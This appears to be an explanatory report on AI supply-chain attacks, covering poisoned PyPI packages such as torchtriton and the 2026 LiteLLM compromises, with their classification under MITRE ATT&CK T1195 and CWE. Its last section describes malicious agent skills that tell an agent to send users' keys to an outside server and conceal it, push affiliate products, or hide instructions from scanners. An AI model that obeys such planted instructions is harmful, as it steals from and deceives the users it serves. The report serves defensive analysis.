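# How compromised code, models and data enter AI systems, and how MITRE's CWE and T1195 classify them

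## What do MITRE's lists describe, and what is the supply chain of an AI system?

Much of an AI system comes from outside the organization that builds it. A company that puts a chatbot on its website writes some of the code but relies on others for software packages, a pretrained model, the text used to train it, and the chips that run it. This outside material and the channels that deliver it make up the AI supply chain. Someone who tampers with one item in the chain can reach everyone who later uses it, often without knowing who they are.

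MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains two public lists that supply much of the vocabulary for describing such attacks. MITRE ATT&CK catalogues attackers' behaviour and gives supply-chain compromise the number T1195. CWE, the Common Weakness Enumeration, lists types of flaw in products. Neither was originally designed for AI. According to MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions*, work on ATT&CK started in 2013 to document how advanced intruders behaved in Windows networks. The CWE programme celebrated its twentieth year in September 2026, and MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) traces it to early efforts to organise knowledge about software security. Both lists have only recently begun to cover models and training data, and whether an entry fits a model or dataset depends on the entry's exact wording.

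### The suppliers behind one chatbot

Suppose a company wants a chatbot to answer customers' questions about its products. Its developers begin with code. They install PyTorch, a library for training and running neural networks, perhaps LangChain to link several prompts into one workflow, and a program such as vLLM to serve the finished model to users. Each of these is a dependency, a software package that another program needs, and installing one normally also installs other packages that the developers didn't choose. The code also includes build tools, the automated services that test, assemble and release the chatbot whenever a developer changes something. Engineers usually call these services CI/CD, short for continuous integration and continuous delivery.

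In *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) assembled a reference stack of 48 open-source projects with documented production use. They counted 4,664 direct dependencies, about 97 per project. Tracing those dependencies further brought the total to 11,508 packages, and the whole stack came to roughly 392 million lines of code. The stack covers the stages from data collection to answering user queries, so a firm that only downloads and serves a model would need a fraction of it, though still more code than its developers could read.

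The company next downloads a model from a public hub, most likely Hugging Face, which Cesarano and Monperrus describe as the de facto distribution hub for open-weight AI. Weights are the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. They come in a model repository, which also holds configuration, templates and sometimes loading code. The publisher may have fine-tuned someone else's model, merged it with another or compressed it, in which case the model also has suppliers less visible than the publisher.

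A developer can open a script or a configuration file and work out what it does, but nobody can do that with weights. Cesarano and Monperrus therefore separate symbolic artifacts (scripts, templates, container images) from trained artifacts (weights and whatever people derive from them). They say this difference makes it hard to verify how weights were produced. A hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, can confirm that the weights on the company's server match the ones the publisher uploaded, but not that the publisher trained them on the data and by the procedure it claims. Two training runs from the same inputs do not give identical weights, so an auditor cannot check the claim by repeating the run and comparing the results.

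Data reaches the chatbot by several routes. The pretrained model learned from text that its publisher gathered, and the company may have no way to inspect that text. If the company fine-tunes the model, training it further on a smaller set of examples, it may buy those examples or hire annotators to label them. The chatbot may also look things up in a document store when it answers, and the company can update that store at any time without changing the model. Conversation logs sometimes become training data for the next version. As Cesarano and Monperrus point out, an outside source can change its content or format without changing its version number, and the change then enters the dataset unnoticed unless the company recorded the state of the source when it collected the data.

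All of this runs on servers and accelerators, the chips that do most of the arithmetic. The rest of the chain consists of code, models and data. These can overlap, since a model repository that includes loading code delivers both code and a model. Definitions of the supply chain also differ. Cesarano and Monperrus include only software, and treat weights and datasets as things that the software handles.

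### ATT&CK and the scope of T1195

In ATT&CK, a tactic is the attacker's goal, a technique is a way of reaching it, and a sub-technique is a more specific form of the technique. In MITRE's example of password theft, the tactic is credential access, the technique is dumping credentials from a machine, and one sub-technique is taking them from LSA Secrets, a protected store in Windows. A procedure is what an attacker actually did in a particular case, and it can combine several techniques. For example, an intruder who uses the scripting tool PowerShell to inject code into a Windows process and read passwords from its memory has used three techniques.

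Release 20 of ATT&CK, dated 13 October 2026, has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for company networks and cloud systems, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). MITRE's *Get Started* says the matrix documents only behaviour observed in the real world, but in practice MITRE also draws on published research where a new technique closely resembles what attackers commonly do. An attack that only researchers have carried out may still lack an entry, however well it works.

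T1195 belongs to the tactic Initial Access, which MITRE describes as the adversary trying to get into a network. Phishing and the use of stolen accounts belong to the same tactic. The parent entry, MITRE's *Supply Chain Compromise* (2018), defines the technique as manipulating products, or the mechanisms that deliver them, "prior to receipt by a final consumer" to compromise data or systems. It lists stages at which this can happen, including development tools, source-code repositories, update channels and the interception of goods in transit.

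T1195 differs from related techniques in that the victim receives a product that is already compromised and usually installs it willingly. If an intruder instead breaks into a company's IT contractor and enters the company through the contractor's existing connection, nobody has altered a product, and ATT&CK classifies the attack under a separate technique, Trusted Relationship (T1199).

| Entry | What the attacker alters | Version and last change |
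|---|---|---|
| T1195, Supply Chain Compromise | Any product or delivery mechanism, before the final consumer receives it | 1.7, 24 October 2025 |
| T1195.001, Compromise Software Dependencies and Development Tools | Packages, build components, files that configure or instruct development tools | 2.0, 3 November 2026 |
| T1195.002, Compromise Software Supply Chain | Application software: its source code, its update channel or its compiled releases | 1.1, 24 October 2025 |
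| T1195.003, Compromise Hardware Supply Chain | Hardware components and firmware | 1.1, 15 April 2025 |

The version numbers for T1195, T1195.002 and T1195.003 are those on MITRE's site earlier in 2026, before release 20.

The text on dependencies and development tools in MITRE's *Supply Chain Compromise* is the most recent of the four, and its move to a whole version number marks a major change. It covers malicious additions to popular packages, the re-registration of abandoned package names, and typosquatting, which is publishing a package under a name easily mistaken for a well-known one. It also covers CI/CD components such as GitHub Actions, which are reusable build steps that many projects share, and it now covers the instruction files that AI coding agents read.

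T1195.002 concerns finished applications. MITRE's *Supply Chain Compromise* (2020) lists the SolarWinds case as an example, in which the group APT29 reached some victims through a tampered update of Orion, an IT management product. It also lists the 3CX case, in which attackers first compromised an outdated trading application that someone then downloaded and ran inside 3CX's network. From there, the attackers modified the build environments for the software 3CX distributes to customers. This was a second-order compromise, in which attackers use access gained through one supplier to compromise the next.

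The two sub-techniques can be hard to tell apart. MITRE files SolarWinds and 3CX under T1195.002, presumably because a finished application carried the malicious code to the victims, but both also involved tampering with a build process, which sounds like T1195.001. A poisoned package in the chatbot could plausibly fall under either. The company's developers receive a bad dependency, and if the company ships the chatbot to customers as a desktop program with that package inside, the customers receive a bad application. The parent entry does not define "final consumer", so the classification depends on whether the analyst applies the term to the developers or the customers.

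None of the four entries mentions model weights or training data. The word "products" in the parent definition is broad enough to include them, but the same entry also refers to components of hardware or software, and each sub-technique covers one or the other. An analyst classifying a backdoored model must first decide whether weights are software.

T1195.003, the hardware entry in MITRE's *Supply Chain Compromise* (2020), covers tampered components and firmware in devices such as servers, workstations and network equipment, so it covers none of the three parts. Its wording would include an accelerator, though MITRE does not name one.

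MITRE keeps a separate catalogue, ATLAS, for attacks on AI systems. Like ATT&CK, it is organized into tactics and techniques. Its counterpart to T1195 is AML.T0010, AI Supply Chain Compromise.

### CWE and the levels of weakness

CWE lists types of weakness found in products. MITRE's *CWE Glossary* defines a weakness as a condition in a software, firmware, hardware or service component that could, under certain circumstances, help introduce vulnerabilities. A vulnerability is an exploitable flaw that results from a weakness and harms confidentiality, integrity or availability. According to the Open Source Security Foundation's *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)*, a CWE identifier refers to a type of flaw, while a CVE identifier is given to a particular flaw in a particular product once it is publicly known.

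Path traversal shows the difference between a CWE and a CVE. A program accepts a file name from a user but doesn't restrict it to the intended folder, so a name containing "../" can lead elsewhere on the disk. This type of mistake is CWE-22. If researchers find it in ten unrelated products, each case gets its own CVE identifier, and all ten can be mapped to CWE-22 as the root cause.

CWE weaknesses have four levels of abstraction. Pillars are the most abstract. Incorrect Calculation (CWE-682), for example, names a mistake without indicating where it occurs or what it affects. A class is a little narrower but still independent of any language or technology, such as Uncontrolled Resource Consumption (CWE-400), which applies to resources of any type. A base weakness, such as CWE-22, has enough detail for an engineer to work out how to detect and prevent it. A variant is tied to a kind of product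 or language, such as Use of sizeof() on a Pointer Type (CWE-467), which can only occur in languages that have pointers.

MITRE assigns CWE entries to levels by how many of five dimensions they specify: behaviour, property, technology, language and resource. In its glossary, a class specifies one or two, a base two or three, and a variant three to five. The shorter definitions in MITRE's *CWE Mapping Guidance* list two for a class. Because the ranges overlap, an entry's level is partly a matter of judgement.

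CWE 5.0, which MITRE released on 28 October 2026, has 1,477 entries, of which 956 are weaknesses. The others include categories and views. A category, such as Configuration (CWE-16), groups entries that share a characteristic. A view is a set of entries selected for some purpose, such as the weaknesses that can appear in C programs or, since April 2026, those related to AI products.

MITRE prohibits mapping a vulnerability to a category or a view, that is, recording either one as its root cause. This is because a category such as "Configuration" shows an engineer where to look on the list but not what somebody did wrong. A label on each entry page shows whether mapping to that entry is acceptable, discouraged or prohibited. Because people often confused categories with classes, which are real weaknesses, MITRE renamed categories "groupings" in version 5.0. Most published mappings predate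 the change and use the old word. A parallel version, 4.21, supports tools that still read the earlier format.

### One event in both lists

Suppose an attacker steals the password of someone who publishes packages on a small registry. The attacker logs in and finds that the upload form accepts file names containing "../". The registry's storage folders have overly broad permissions, so the attacker can use such a name to overwrite another publisher's popular package. That night the chatbot company's build server fetches the package and runs it.

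ATT&CK describes what the attacker did. Logging in with the stolen password is Valid Accounts (T1078), and planting code in a package that others depend on is T1195.001. CWE describes the flaws that made the attack possible, here CWE-22 in the upload form and CWE-732, insecure permissions, on the folders. The attack has two entries in each list, but the entries do not correspond one to one.

The technique and the weakness in this example can change independently. If the attacker had published a new package under a look-alike name, the technique would still be T1195.001, but the attack would not have involved the upload form or the folder permissions. If the same path-traversal flaw had been in the company's own public website and the attacker had come in through it, the weakness would still be CWE-22, but the technique would be Exploit Public-Facing Application (T1190) and no supplier would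 be involved. A fixed one-to-one table therefore cannot translate T1195 into CWE numbers.

A single flaw may need several CWE numbers. MITRE calls a sequence of weaknesses a chain when one creates the conditions for the next. For example, an integer overflow can lead a program to reserve too little memory and then write past the end of it. In a composite, all the component weaknesses must be present at the same time, and removing any one of them eliminates or sharply reduces the risk.

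MITRE publishes some links between its lists. A third list, CAPEC, describes attack patterns, which are common ways of exploiting weaknesses, and MITRE links one of CAPEC's hardware patterns to the technique T1195.003. An analyst still has to establish from the facts of the case which weakness, if any, the attacker used.

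## How does malicious code enter through packages and build tools?

Python developers install most of their packages from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public site where anyone can claim an unused name and upload code under it. The standard installer, pip, fetches a package by name along with its dependencies. The code in these packages then runs with whatever access the developer or build server has. npm does the same job for JavaScript. An attacker can get code onto those machines by getting the developer or the installer to fetch a malicious package, or by taking over a legitimate one.

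### Lookalike, abandoned and private names

Typosquatters don't need to break into anything. They register an unused package name that developers might enter when they mistype or misremember the real one. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), about 700 to 800 new projects appear on the index every day, and most of its malware arrives as new packages. Some of these malicious packages imitate a known name, and attackers promote others directly to potential victims. The damage from typosquatting is limited because a project that already lists the correct name is safe from it.

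Attackers can use abandoned package names to reach people who have made no mistake. When the owner of a package deletes it, an attacker can register the name again and publish a newer version. Any project that still lists the old dependency may then fetch the attacker's code. MITRE cites a September 2024 article by Ravie Lakshmanan on researchers who found over 22,000 removed PyPI packages open to this kind of takeover, whether or not anyone had attacked them.

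Organizations also serve some packages from their own index instead of PyPI. If pip searches both indexes and finds the same package name in each, it installs only one of the packages. An attacker who learns the name of a private package can register that name on PyPI, and pip may then install the attacker's package instead of the private one. Security researchers call this dependency confusion.

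This happened to PyTorch in December 2022. The project published experimental "nightly" builds through its own index, and those builds depended on a package called torchtriton from the same index. Someone uploaded a malicious package to PyPI under that name. Pip installed the public copy because "the PyPI index takes precedence", according to the PyTorch team's explanation quoted in Sophos' *PyTorch machine learning toolkit pwned from Christmas to New Year*. The attacker needed only a package name that was unclaimed on PyPI, not access to PyTorch's accounts or servers.

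The PyTorch Foundation's *Compromised PyTorch-nightly dependency chain between December 25th and December 30th, 2022* (2022) told everyone who had installed the nightly build on Linux through pip in those six days to remove it immediately. According to Bitdefender's *PyTorch identifies malicious dependency in its nightly build*, the malicious package could collect usernames, environment variables, the machine's account list, and files from the user's home directory, including Git settings and the SSH keys that developers use to log in to other machines. It sent the data out through encrypted DNS queries, which resemble the lookups computers make to find addresses. The package's creator claimed to have meant no harm and to have deleted the data. Wiz's *Malicious PyTorch dependency 'torchtriton' on PyPI* noted that nobody had verified this and advised affected users to revoke their secrets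 anyway.

### Stolen credentials and build components

Attackers can also publish under a package's real name by stealing a maintainer's API token, which the package index accepts in place of a password. Maintainers often use these tokens to upload releases. PyPI's tokens are long-lived, so a thief can use one well after the theft. To users, the malicious release looks like an ordinary update from a project they already rely on.

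Many projects keep these tokens in their build pipeline, where other components, such as GitHub Actions, may be able to read them. A project often selects an Action by a tag, such as a version number. The Action's owner, or anyone who has taken over the owner's account, can move the tag to different code. Every pipeline that uses the tag then runs the new code the next time it starts. MITRE notes that malicious code in an Action can collect credentials from a running build or insert further components into the pipeline. Because Actions often depend on other Actions, one compromise can spread to many repositories.

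PyPI describes a cycle in which malware steals tokens from developers' machines, attackers use the tokens to publish malware in other popular packages, and those packages steal more tokens. The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026 was part of this cycle.

### From Trivy to LiteLLM, March 2026

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that lets an application send requests to many companies' models through one interface. Its servers often hold API keys for several model providers, which makes them attractive to thieves.

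The attack began with Trivy, a vulnerability scanner from Aqua Security. On 19 March, a cybercriminal group called TeamPCP used stolen credentials to publish a malicious version of Trivy, according to Help Net Security's *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026). BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* identifies the hijacked account as the service account aqua-bot. The attackers used it to push version 0.69.4 to GitHub and to Docker registries, which distribute software as ready-to-run images. They also altered 75 of the 76 tags of trivy-action, the GitHub Action that runs the scanner.

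LiteLLM's pipeline ran Trivy as a security check. JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* explains that the scanning script always installed the newest version of Trivy without verifying a checksum, so it automatically fetched the malicious one. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, describe two other causes: every step of the pipeline shared one environment, and that environment held long-lived credentials for publishing to PyPI and Docker registries. Trivy could therefore read the publishing credentials, even though it did not need them to scan.

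On 24 March at 10:39 UTC, the attackers published LiteLLM 1.82.7 on PyPI, and 1.82.8 soon afterwards. Initial evidence in LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) indicated that the attackers bypassed the project's release workflow and uploaded the packages directly. The malicious code never entered the project's GitHub repository. Researchers at the security firm Endor Labs, cited in ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise*, also found it only in the PyPI packages.

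The two versions started their malware differently. In 1.82.7 the attackers hid it in proxy_server.py, part of the gateway, and according to HiddenLayer's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) it ran when a program imported the proxy module. An application that used LiteLLM without loading that module would not have set it off. Version 1.82.8 contained the same code plus a file named litellm_init.pth. Python processes .pth files whenever it starts, and a line in such a file can run code, so any Python program in the affected environment could start the malware, even one that did not use LiteLLM. PyPI described the malware as running "on install", which is too simple for 1.82.7.

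A mistake by the attackers helped expose the second version. Each Python process the malware launched triggered the .pth file again, which launched another process, until the machine ran out of memory. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* describes how a user named McMahon traced his computer's freeze to the package and published his findings.

The malware searched for environment variables, SSH keys, database passwords, and credentials for cloud services and Kubernetes, a system for running software across many servers. It encrypted what it found and sent it to an unrelated domain that resembled LiteLLM's own. The Endor Labs researchers found that it could also install a persistent backdoor and try to spread to every server in a Kubernetes cluster.

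#### How long the packages were available

LiteLLM's maintainers say the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. But PyPI reports that 2 hours and 32 minutes passed between upload and quarantine, and counts more than 119,000 downloads in that time.

PyPI's figure is more credible, partly because PyPI imposed the quarantine itself. The download count also supports it. PyPI estimates that people normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute. Over 152 minutes, 119,000 downloads average roughly 780 a minute, a little under half the normal rate, which is plausible if the rest of the installs asked for older versions. Over 40 minutes, they would average nearly 3,000 a minute, well above the usual rate for all versions together. The download count doesn't show how many machines were infected, however, because one build server can fetch the package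 many times.

Help Net Security reported in August that the security firm Hudson Rock had obtained a 153 GB archive of 433,909 files from the theft and linked part of it to 2,488 corporate domains. Another firm, CloudSEK, counted a similar number of organizations in a separate dataset but stressed that they were exposed, not confirmed as breached.

According to LiteLLM, the attack did not affect its hosted service, people who installed from the GitHub source, or those who stayed on version 1.82.6 or earlier. Its official Docker image was also unaffected because the build used fixed dependency versions and did not rely on the malicious packages. People who had never chosen LiteLLM could still be affected if another package, such as an AI agent framework, installed the latest version as a dependency.

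Datadog Security Labs reported that TeamPCP continued its campaign after LiteLLM by compromising the real telnyx package on 27 March. The package connects programs to telephone services. PyPI took 3 hours and 42 minutes to quarantine the compromised releases.

### The second LiteLLM compromise, October 2026

LiteLLM's maintainers rebuilt their release process after the March attack. Dholakia's *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* describes isolated environments for tests and scans, signed Docker images, and Trusted Publishing, which replaces long-lived PyPI tokens with short-lived credentials. These changes addressed the weaknesses that the attackers had used. However, according to LiteLLM, the rebuilt pipeline "built, signed and published" a malicious version, 1.107.0, on 21 October.

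LiteLLM's first explanation of the attack changed within days. On the day of the attack, LiteLLM suspected that someone had taken GitHub tokens from the logs of an internal server. It later warned that parts of this account were inaccurate or incomplete, and published a full analysis on 23 October. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* reports that, according to this analysis, the events leading to the attack began on 27 May, when a file containing the master key to an experimental LiteLLM service went into a public repository. The team flagged the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key.

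On 10 October the attacker used that key to enter the service and extract a GitHub token belonging to the organization's owner, which gave access to all of LiteLLM's repositories. From there the attacker obtained tokens for two more engineers. Releases normally required approval from an account tied to a particular device, but earlier that week the team had relaxed the rule to let any two engineers trigger and approve a release. The attacker used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it.

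IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, a German account of the attack, reports that the attacker used the owner's token to turn off protection on the release branch and change the workflow to take its source from Berri-AI/litellm, whose name differs from the genuine BerriAI/litellm only by a hyphen. The official source tag for 1.107.0 stayed clean, but the pipeline built and signed different code.

The malicious package was on PyPI from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). The Vanguard USA reports about 49,000 downloads, citing Wiz. Unlike the March attack, the October attack also affected the official Docker images. Several tags, including "latest", pointed to the malicious build until 14:20 UTC. Earlier versions and the private registry for enterprise customers were safe.

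The malware again ran whenever Python started. It looked for the login files of coding tools such as Claude and Cursor, and for model providers' credentials in LiteLLM's database. About four and a half hours after the theft, Wiz researchers saw the attacker testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models the credentials gave access to. They linked this to LLMjacking, in which criminals run models on someone else's account. Help Net Security's report does not attribute the October attack to any group.

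| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Way in | Malicious Trivy release in the build pipeline | Master key that nobody had revoked, then stolen GitHub tokens |
| Publication | Attackers uploaded directly to PyPI | Attacker used LiteLLM's own release pipeline |
| Versions | 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 1.107.0 |
| Time on PyPI | 2 h 32 min (PyPI) or about 40 min (LiteLLM) | 1 h 44 min |
| Official Docker images | Unaffected | Affected |

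### Choosing between T1195.001 and T1195.002

For an application that installs LiteLLM as a dependency, both compromises are T1195.001, because an attacker altered the package before the application's developers received it from PyPI. MITRE lists TeamPCP under this sub-technique for attacks on packages in npm, VS Code, Docker and PyPI. Typosquatting and re-registered names also belong there. The entry does not name dependency confusion, but torchtriton fits its general description of malicious code reaching users through a dependency.

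The case for T1195.002 is that its description includes "replacing compiled releases with a modified version", and in both LiteLLM attacks the release contained malicious code that was absent from the public source. MITRE's examples of the sub-technique look similar. They include a signed version of CCleaner that contained malware, and SUNSPOT, a program that inserted a backdoor into SolarWinds Orion during its build. The October attack resembles both because the attacker tampered with the build and the resulting release carried LiteLLM's signature.

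The method of tampering therefore does not distinguish the two sub-techniques. Each attack is better classified by what the victim received, as with the chatbot's poisoned package.

| Whose position | What they received | Label |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM's maintainers in March | A malicious scanner in their build pipeline | T1195.001 |
| A developer whose application imports LiteLLM | A malicious dependency | T1195.001 |
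| A company that runs the LiteLLM gateway as a finished application | A malicious application release | T1195.002 is defensible |
| A customer of a vendor that shipped a product with the bad LiteLLM version inside | A malicious application | T1195.002 |
| LiteLLM's maintainers in October | No compromised product; the attacker used a leaked key and stolen tokens | Not T1195 |

In March, LiteLLM was the victim of one supply-chain compromise and then the channel for another, which makes the March attack a second-order compromise. In October the attacker entered with credentials. ATT&CK covers the use of stolen credentials under other techniques, including Valid Accounts (T1078), so T1195 applies only from the point where people installed version 1.107.0. Because the technique can differ from one victim to the next, an incident report that gives one label for the whole chain should state which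 victim the label describes.

### Testing five CWE entries

CWE labels also depend on where a product sits in the supply chain, because a weakness belongs to a particular product. A malicious package, the application that installs it and the pipeline that built it can each have a different weakness, or none.

CWE-506, Embedded Malicious Code, is the easiest to apply. In CWE's 4.x releases, it covers products that contain code that appears to be malicious, which describes the torchtriton package on PyPI, Trivy 0.69.4 and all three bad LiteLLM releases. It applies regardless of how the code got there, so it does little to help an engineer prevent the next case. An application that installed LiteLLM 1.82.7 also contains malicious code in a sense, but CWE-506 is more useful as a label for the package.

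#### CWE-427 and torchtriton

CWE-427, Uncontrolled Search Path Element, applies when a product looks for resources in several places and an attacker controls one of them. The usual example is a program that searches for a code library in a folder that anyone can write to. The 4.x text also describes package managers that search a public repository before a private one, as happened with torchtriton. The flaw was in how PyTorch's nightly installation found its dependencies, and it existed before anyone uploaded the malicious package.

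CWE-427 does not fit the LiteLLM attack, since PyPI was the right place to look for LiteLLM and pip found the right name there. Python reads the .pth file from a folder at startup, but the attackers didn't need write access to that folder because the user's own installer put the file there. CWE-427 does not describe a typosquat either, because the developer asks for the wrong name and the installer correctly fetches it.

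#### CWE-829 and CWE-1357

CWE-829, Inclusion of Functionality from Untrusted Control Sphere, covers products that include executable code from a source outside the group their developers intended to trust. A typosquat meets that definition because the developer meant to include code from one publisher and got it from another. So does torchtriton, which came from a stranger's PyPI account instead of PyTorch's index. A re-registered name is also a reasonable fit, since someone the developer never chose now controls the package.

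LiteLLM users, however, trusted LiteLLM's releases and got one through the official channel while someone else temporarily controlled it. An analyst could argue that this put the package outside the intended group, but then CWE-829 would apply to every compromised supplier, even when the user's product had no flaw of its own. The October pipeline appears to fit CWE-829 better because it took code from a lookalike repository. But the attacker had changed the workflow to do this, so the inclusion resulted from the attack and was not the weakness that allowed it.

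CWE-1357, Reliance on Insufficiently Trustworthy Component, is a broader, class-level entry for products that use a component not trusted enough to meet their needs for security, reliability or maintenance. One of its narrower entries, CWE-1104, covers unmaintained components and suits an application that still depends on an abandoned package. It suits LiteLLM less well, because the project was popular and active, and a developer had no obvious reason to distrust it on 23 March. Applying CWE-1357 on the 24th would rely on hindsight unless the developer had ignored an earlier warning. The argument for applying it in October is somewhat stronger because of the March incident, though the maintainers had improved their defences since then.

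#### CWE-494 and the hash check

CWE-494, Download of Code Without Integrity Check, applies when a product downloads code and runs it without sufficiently verifying its origin and integrity. LiteLLM's pipeline fit this description well in March. It fetched the newest version of Trivy and ran it in an environment that held publishing credentials, without comparing the file with any version the maintainers had approved.

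An application that installed LiteLLM is harder to judge because pip does perform a check. PyPI publishes a hash for each file, and pip rejects a download that doesn't match it, such as a file damaged or altered in transit. But on 24 March the attackers uploaded their packages to PyPI with valid credentials, so PyPI published hashes of the malicious files, and the check passed when a user downloaded version 1.82.7.

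The attacker cannot use PyPI to change a hash that a developer recorded before the attack. If a developer's lock file, a list of exact dependencies, specified LiteLLM 1.82.6 and its hash, the installer would have requested that version even after 1.82.7 appeared, and it would have refused any file that didn't match the hash. But a developer who created the lock file during the attack could have recorded the malicious file's hash, and the installer would then have accepted that file.

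In March, fixing the version number alone would have protected that developer, because the malicious code arrived under new version numbers. A hash also protects against a publisher, or someone who has stolen the publisher's credentials, changing the content behind an existing label, as happened with the trivy-action tags. PyPI does not count the output of pip freeze as a lock file because it lists packages and versions without hashes. PyPI estimated from download figures that 40 to 50 per cent of LiteLLM installs during the attack had no fixed version. CWE-494 is a reasonable label for applications that installed LiteLLM without a fixed version, if the analyst takes "sufficiently" in its definition to require more than the index's own hash.

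In October, even a signature check on the Docker image could have passed, because LiteLLM's own pipeline had signed the image. A valid signature showed that the image came from that pipeline, but not that the pipeline had used the right source.

None of the five entries covers Trivy's access to the publishing credentials in March. CWE-522, Insufficiently Protected Credentials, is a closer match, and it applies to LiteLLM's build system rather than to the package or the applications that installed it. The failure to revoke the master key before October is harder to classify because it was a lapse by the people running the service, and CWE lists flaws in products.

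## How can instruction files for AI coding agents carry an attack?

The malware in the LiteLLM releases was Python code. Developers who use AI coding agents also install text files that can lead to the same kind of credential theft, even if they contain no code. A coding agent is a program in which a language model reads a project, edits its files and runs commands on the developer's machine. Its behaviour depends partly on text files that come with a project or that the developer downloads separately.

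### What an agent reads before it acts

One of these files is tasks.json, in which a project lists routine commands for an editor such as VS Code to run. Some commands can start when a developer opens the project. *Beyond source code* (Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra, 2026) describes a malicious tasks.json, from a folder named "coding-challenge", that led to code being downloaded from GitHub and run in memory. The attack resembled campaigns, frequently attributed to North Korean groups, that use fake technical tests to trick IT professionals into infecting their own computers. Someone submitted the file to VirusTotal, Google's file-scanning service, on 19 March 2026, and the antivirus engines there did not detect it for several days.

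Other configuration files determine which services the agent contacts. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra also found two settings files that redirected requests by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, from Anthropic's servers to third-party ones. Whoever runs such a server can read the developer's prompts and source code, and could plausibly send back harmful instructions.

A skill is a folder that teaches an agent a particular task, such as summarizing videos. Its main file, SKILL.md, explains the task in ordinary language, and the folder may also hold scripts and further documents. The agent loads the skill when a task calls for it and follows it with the agent's own permissions. According to Snyk (2026), those permissions let OpenClaw, a personal AI agent, use the command line, access the user's files and stored credentials, send messages, and keep memory between sessions. OpenClaw's users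 get skills from a public registry called ClawHub. In February 2026, anyone with a SKILL.md file and a GitHub account at least a week old could publish there.

### Why plain language can work like a program

Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra found a skill that instructed the agent to send API keys, tokens and configuration files to an outside server as "maintenance", and advised it not to mention this to the user. A script that did the same would have to open the files and make a network connection, which a scanner could look for. The skill only had to describe the result, because the agent could work out the commands itself. A scanner that compares files with known malicious code had nothing to match, and the skill had gone undetected for nearly two months when they wrote about it.

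An instruction file, unlike a program, can have different effects depending on the model that reads it. Trend Micro tested a skill that called for installing a fake command-line tool. With Claude Opus 4.5, the agent recognized the trick and stopped. With GPT-4o, an older model, it either installed the tool silently or kept prompting the user to install it.

Some harmful skills never install malware. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, describes money-radar, a skill that offered advice on banks and brokerages. Before answering any financial question, the skill required the agent to fetch a list of about 60 products from the publisher's server and recommend them through links that earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the list at any time. Another skill had agents pool their users' cryptocurrency in the publisher's wallet so the publisher could buy a new token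 before everyone else.

A scanner that uses a language model to interpret a file can catch some of these instructions, as VirusTotal's did with the "maintenance" skill, but only if it receives the relevant text. Zenity (2026) argues that reading a skill misses behaviour that appears only when an agent runs it, such as fetching new instructions from the web. Zenity's own tool runs each skill in an isolated environment with bait credentials and records what the agent does. Zenity sells agent security, but Unit 42 also found that scanning has limits. One skill's README.md contained a malicious command followed by 22 MB of padding, enough to exceed the file-size limits of many scanners, and VirusTotal returned a clean verdict.

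### MITRE's revision of T1195.001

MITRE added these files to T1195.001 in the November 2026 revision. It names tasks.json and SKILL.md, and warns that such files may pass registry screening because they are natural language or configuration, not executable code. According to MITRE, attackers spread them through misleading names, genuine copies that they later make malicious, and instructions in a secondary document.

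Attackers give malicious skills misleading names, much as they do with packages on PyPI. The security firm Koi (2026) found nearly 30 malicious skills on ClawHub with names such as clawhubb and cllawhub, which imitated the registry's command-line tool. According to Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* (2026), a fake called clawhub had 7,743 downloads before it disappeared from the marketplace on 3 February. Later that day, a Snyk engineer found a renamed copy.

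Attackers can also publish an unmodified copy of a genuine skill, wait for people to install it, and then change its contents. The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* describes this attack on skills.sh, a registry that the software company Vercel runs. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reports that the change came on 11 July 2026 for a family of skills aimed at users of the AI tool Paperclip. By 2 August, the family had more than 1.7 million installs. This is not a count of victims, because one user can install a skill repeatedly and some installs came before the skills turned malicious. Vercel and GitHub removed the skills within 12 hours of Zenity's disclosure, but copies could remain on users' machines.

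In the remaining method, SKILL.md is harmless but sends the agent to another document that contains the malicious instructions. A reviewer who reads only the main file will miss them. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026), which draws on 35,878 submitted skills, is about this kind of concealment. The problem is harder when the other document is on the web. *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues) describes a skill that downloads its own instructions again each time it runs. Its operator could redirect every user's agent at once, though the paper reports no such attack. A recorded hash of SKILL.md would reveal a later change to that file but not to a web page it refers to.

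The rest of MITRE's entry does not yet reflect the new text. Its detection guidance covers package managers, compilers and development environments that write new files and run them, but does not mention agents or skills. None of the entry's examples of known attackers involves a skill, although MITRE cites several reports on malicious skills.

### How many skills on ClawHub were malicious?

In early February 2026, Koi audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, 335 of them apparently from a single campaign that it named ClawHavoc. The ClawHavoc skills had professional-looking documentation with a "prerequisites" section that told users to install a separate program, which was malware. On Macs, the program was Atomic Stealer, which steals passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. On Windows, it came in a password-protected archive that antivirus scanners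 could not open.

The other studies used different samples and criteria. ESET, an antivirus company, scanned skills more widely, and Unit 42 looked for malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked after introducing automated screening.

| Study | Skills examined | Criterion | Number found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, early February | 2,857, all of ClawHub | Malicious | 341 |
| Koi, 16 February | Over 10,700 on ClawHub | Malicious | 824 |
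| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, February | 3,984, almost all from ClawHub | Malicious, confirmed by hand | 76 |
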